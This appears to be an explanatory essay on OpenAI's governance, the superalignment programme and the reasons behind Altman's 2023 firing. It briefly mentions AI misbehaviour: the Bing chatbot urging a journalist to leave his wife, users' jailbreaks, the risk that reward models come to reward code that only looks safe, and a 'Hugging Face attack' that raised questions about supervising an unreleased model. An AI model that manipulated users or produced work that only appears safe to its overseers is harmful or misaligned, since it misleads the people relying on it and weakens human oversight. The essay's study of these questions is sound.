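OpenAI has changed course on advertising since the interview, in which Altman told Roose and Newton that offering ChatGPT free and without ads served the company's mission. In May 2024 he said at Harvard that he found combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and considered ads a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free version and its cheapest subscription, and the tests began in February.

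OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and not sell conversations to advertisers. It defended the ads as a way to pay for wider access, so it could still appeal to its mission. Free access is expensive and probably matters more to the mission than avoiding ads. Still, Altman had presented both as part of the mission, and OpenAI stopped avoiding ads for most users without putting this to a vote.

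### The board's power to dismiss Altman

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman had given a different answer to the question of who could restrain him. "The board can fire me," he said, adding that this was important. He also thought that control of the board should eventually extend to all of humanity. Roose and Newton did not ask him about this, and he did not bring it up.

The directors used that power in November, but Altman was reinstated five days later. Fortune quoted OpenAI's charter during the crisis: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But humanity as a whole had no way to support the directors as the employees and Microsoft supported Altman.

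Altman told Fridman in March 2024 that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. He thought he could defend his own part in it, but conceded that it was now harder to look someone in the eye and say the board could just fire him. This concession undercuts the assurance he had given nine months earlier.

Fridman suggested a kinder reading, that the staff had acted as a check on a board with too much power. This reading has some merit, since the directors had explained themselves badly. But many employees held equity and stood to lose money if the pending share sale fell through, so they had good reasons to want Altman back that the public did not necessarily share.

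### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring changed the nonprofit's ownership more than its control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Fortune (2026) described the restructuring as ceding "almost three-quarters of nonprofit control" to investors and employees, but that fraction refers to ownership.

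The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, secured conditions before letting the plan go ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, the corporation's directors must consider only the charitable mission, not profit, when they decide on safety and security, but have more freedom on other matters. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board without being a member. The foundation's other directors at the time, including Altman, sat on both boards.

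This arrangement has an advantage over that of 2023, because the directors' duty on safety is now a commitment to two state governments that can enforce it. The weakness is that the foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors if they make a bad decision, consists almost entirely of those same directors.

The foundation's critics see the Hugging Face attack as a test of the new structure. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume after a partial fix. Not For Private Gain argues that the nonprofit must answer for those decisions.

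The company's board can still dismiss Altman, though a threat of mass resignation could defeat it again, as in 2023.

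## Safety research, speed and the reasons for the firing

If OpenAI's directors can't easily dismiss Altman, his own view of how fast to develop AI matters more. Roose asked him whether he was secretly an accelerationist. Altman replied that he was not for "all gas, no brakes" and placed himself in the middle. He thought AI would be hugely beneficial but could be disastrous if developers were careless.

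Few people in the industry would disagree with Altman's middle position, which could include delaying a model by a year or by a week. His answer therefore means little unless the reader knows what precautions OpenAI had and whether anyone used them. One was holding back GPT-4 for testing. Another was superalignment, a research programme that Altman explained to the hosts.

### What superalignment was for

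Altman told Roose and Newton that OpenAI had already aligned GPT-4 reasonably well, meaning that the model mostly did what people intended. Superalignment was research on how to do the same for AI more capable than humans.

That is a separate problem because of how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody will be able to check it, and people may reward code that only looks safe. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "our current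 alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

"Reasonably well" was a generous description of GPT-4. The model powered the Bing chatbot that urged Roose to leave his wife, and users kept finding jailbreaks. But people could see and correct these failures, whereas superalignment was about failures that people might not notice. Altman's distinction was sound, and he didn't claim that OpenAI had solved the harder problem.

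Sutskever and Leike led the new team and gave it four years. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast computing power to scale up its work.

### The team's first result

The team published its first result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023, a month after the interview. The team could not test people supervising a superhuman model, because none existed, so it had a weak model supervise a strong one.

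They trained a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

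If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right and the ceiling is 90, a student that gets 75 has recovered half the gap. A student that copies all its supervisor's answers, including the errors, has recovered none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It outperformed its teacher because it had already learned much of what it needed in its earlier training, and the weak labels only had to bring that out. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80 per cent.

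The results on other tasks were worse. In chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was not much weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. On reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligns ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10 per cent. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

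The real problem may also be harder than the version they tested. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who were much better at these tasks than the small model, but there is no such text by superhuman authors. A superhuman model might also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because its training data would contain so many of them. The researchers pointed out both differences. It was a good first paper, and it supported Altman's view that the problem was still open.

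### The promised computing power

When OpenAI set up the team, it promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. The team's budget came from the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between allocations. Murati, who later testified about Altman's attempt to bypass a safety review, was among the executives involved in the refusals.

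One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had defined the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected other teams to contribute, so it could argue that the superalignment team's share was the wrong measure. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

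Even read strictly, the promise committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a share of the total that would shrink as the company bought more chips. That makes OpenAI's failure to give the team anything like that amount look worse. In the terms of Toner's paper, this was an installment cost, meaning a promise to be kept later, but it was so vague that OpenAI could fall short without clearly breaking it.

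Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision to dissolve the team to Bloomberg on 17 May 2024. The Mendocino Voice reported testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, that would wrongly put the end of the team in late 2024. Campbell worked on another team, AGI Readiness, which OpenAI did dissolve late that year, and either she or the reporter seems to have confused the two.

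OpenAI described the change as integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", meaning they would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about future ones. A contributor to Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but a company can care about a risk and still give its chips to products when there aren't enough for both products and safety research. But by August nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had also left, a former colleague told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Some of those who left had co-written the weak-to-strong paper.

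When Altman described the programme in the interview, OpenAI was probably already underfunding it, though the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short from the start. Five others said the shortage got worse after the firing, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Both accounts imply that the shortage began before the firing.

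OpenAI has slowed down since then, most clearly when it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026. However, it publicized Superalignment heavily and then barely used it to slow its work.

### An optimist and a less optimistic board

Looking back at their interview after the firing, Roose and Newton suggested that Altman was fired because he was optimistic about AI and OpenAI's board was less so.

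Several things at the time supported the view that the board fired Altman over safety concerns. The Information reported that Sutskever told staff on the afternoon of the firing that this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". The Times reported that he had become increasingly worried about the dangers of OpenAI's technology and thought Altman was paying too little attention to them. Toner had praised Anthropic in print for holding back its chatbot. The directors then hired Shear, who had said in September that he wanted AI development to slow to a tenth or a fifth of its speed.

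Toner also made a remark that weekend that fits the hosts' reading. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever recalls a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. She had a point, since the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company, but it is hard to imagine Altman making it. Sutskever disagreed with her, thinking that the answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'", which may help explain why he changed sides.

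These facts show that some directors worried more about AI than Altman did, but not that the board fired him over this difference. Most of the direct evidence suggests other reasons.

The directors' announcement mentioned candour but not safety. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices. Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Both men were trying to calm people, and Shear's wording does not rule out a general disagreement. But Shear added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The directors had also first replaced Altman with Murati, the executive in charge of the technology behind those products, who would be an odd choice for a board that wanted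 to stop selling them.

WilmerHale's lawyers came to a similar conclusion. OpenAI reported in its summary of their review that the board fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, because a dispute over safety would be more damaging to a company that sells AI.

The former directors had no such interest, and they gave much the same reason. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Newsday (2026) reported. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the complaints that senior managers were bringing to the board. Murati said her own criticism was "completely management related", according to Peters (2026). The firing was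 probably about trust, since both Altman's critics and the company that reinstated him say it was.

The Times had also reported that Sutskever resented his shrinking role at OpenAI. He may have, and that could have made him more critical of Altman, but it would not explain the votes of three directors who didn't work there.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever made the fullest case against Altman in a 52-page memo. It begins by alleging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying," undermines his executives and sets them against one another. Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman. Together, the two memos may be the roughly seventy-page file that The New Yorker described.

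Reporters disagree about how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence for the directors. It was about a year according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026), and months according to a CNN report in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In his deposition, Sutskever said he talked to the independent directors first and collected screenshots when they asked him to. So the year probably refers to how long he had doubted Altman, and the collecting took less time.

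The memo was weakly sourced, as Sutskever admitted under questioning. Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati. She had also told him a story she heard from Lightcap, that Altman had been pushed out of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever included it without checking it with Lightcap. Nor did he ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

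Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony are therefore not independent evidence about GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever knew Altman firsthand from eight years of working with him, and he did not withdraw the charge of lying. Murati also confirmed her part under oath. Khaleej Times quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Secondhand evidence was a good reason to investigate, and Sutskever had suggested in the memo whom the directors might talk to. WilmerHale found that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

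### Why candour was also a safety matter

The two competing explanations for the firing, safety and honesty, partly overlap because the outside directors relied on Altman's reports to know whether OpenAI's safety checks were working.

A board that no longer believes such reports can have a safety reason to replace the chief executive even if it thinks every existing product is safe, because it no longer expects to be told about an unsafe one. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever said in court that he thought the way Altman behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely, according to a Reuters report that the radio station 97.9 WEVE ran.

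This also explains how WilmerHale could rule out product safety concerns as a reason for the firing without contradicting Toner. She complained about what the directors were told, while WilmerHale's finding was about the directors' fears about the products. The ChatGPT, India and GPT-4 Turbo episodes involved both product safety and what the directors were told.

The argument has limits because directors of any company need honest reports, and directors who dislike a manager for other reasons can conveniently claim that they couldn't trust him on safety. It also does little to support the hosts' theory. A board could fire a chief executive for misleading it even if it shared his optimism about AI, or keep one it believed despite being gloomier than he was. The difference in optimism probably made the directors less willing to give Altman the benefit of the doubt, but there is little evidence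 that it did more than that.

### Altman's defence and the two processes

In May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," Bloomberg Government reported. Altman called himself an honest businessman, attributed the dispute with the directors to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He described the firing as an "incredible betrayal".

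This defends his intentions but does not establish that what he told the directors was accurate. Somebody who tells people what they want to hear can mislead them without planning to. He had given a similar answer in May 2024, after Vox reported that OpenAI could take back the equity of departing employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such powers. Chief executives sign many documents, so he may well not have known, but a board can't rely on a chief executive who doesn't know what he has signed, even if he is honest.

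Altman has a better complaint about how the directors treated him. They never put the accusations to him before they voted, and he testified that he wasn't aware of some of them. WilmerHale criticised the directors for this and for giving key stakeholders no notice. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman's return within five days suggests this fear was reasonable. But surprise only helped them win the vote. They then had to persuade 770 employees, with no investigation to cite, and they gave no examples. A short inquiry by outside lawyers before the vote would have been riskier for them but much harder to dismiss.

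By contrast, the later review was thorough but secret. OpenAI says that WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but the company published only a summary of a few paragraphs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, calls the investigation "mostly fake" and objects that it produced no public report. A forum writer in *An OA update* repeats hearsay that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality, which could have discouraged current employees from speaking freely.

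"Mostly fake" is hard to reconcile with one finding that was awkward for Altman. The directors' public statement had accused him of a lack of candour, and the lawyers concluded that it "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and their reasons for it. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their discretion. OpenAI did not say in its summary whether the accusation was true. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does little to clear him, because plenty of conduct would allow a board to dismiss a chief executive without requiring it to. The people who commissioned and summarised the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they needed to publish more than this if they wanted outsiders to believe them.

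### Whether Altman saw it coming

Roose and Newton inferred from the recording that Altman had no idea he was about to be fired. They were probably right. The best evidence, which came out later, is that Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak.

Altman knew the board was divided. Sutskever testified that after Toner's paper came out, he talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and that he supported the idea at one point. Altman would have had some reason to think that Toner was the director at risk of removal and that Sutskever was on his side.

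In the interview Altman mentions "bigger problems in my life right now", which is much more likely to be an ordinary remark from a busy man than a hint about his firing that Friday. That same week, demand after the developer conference had exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity, and he had to stop taking new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT.
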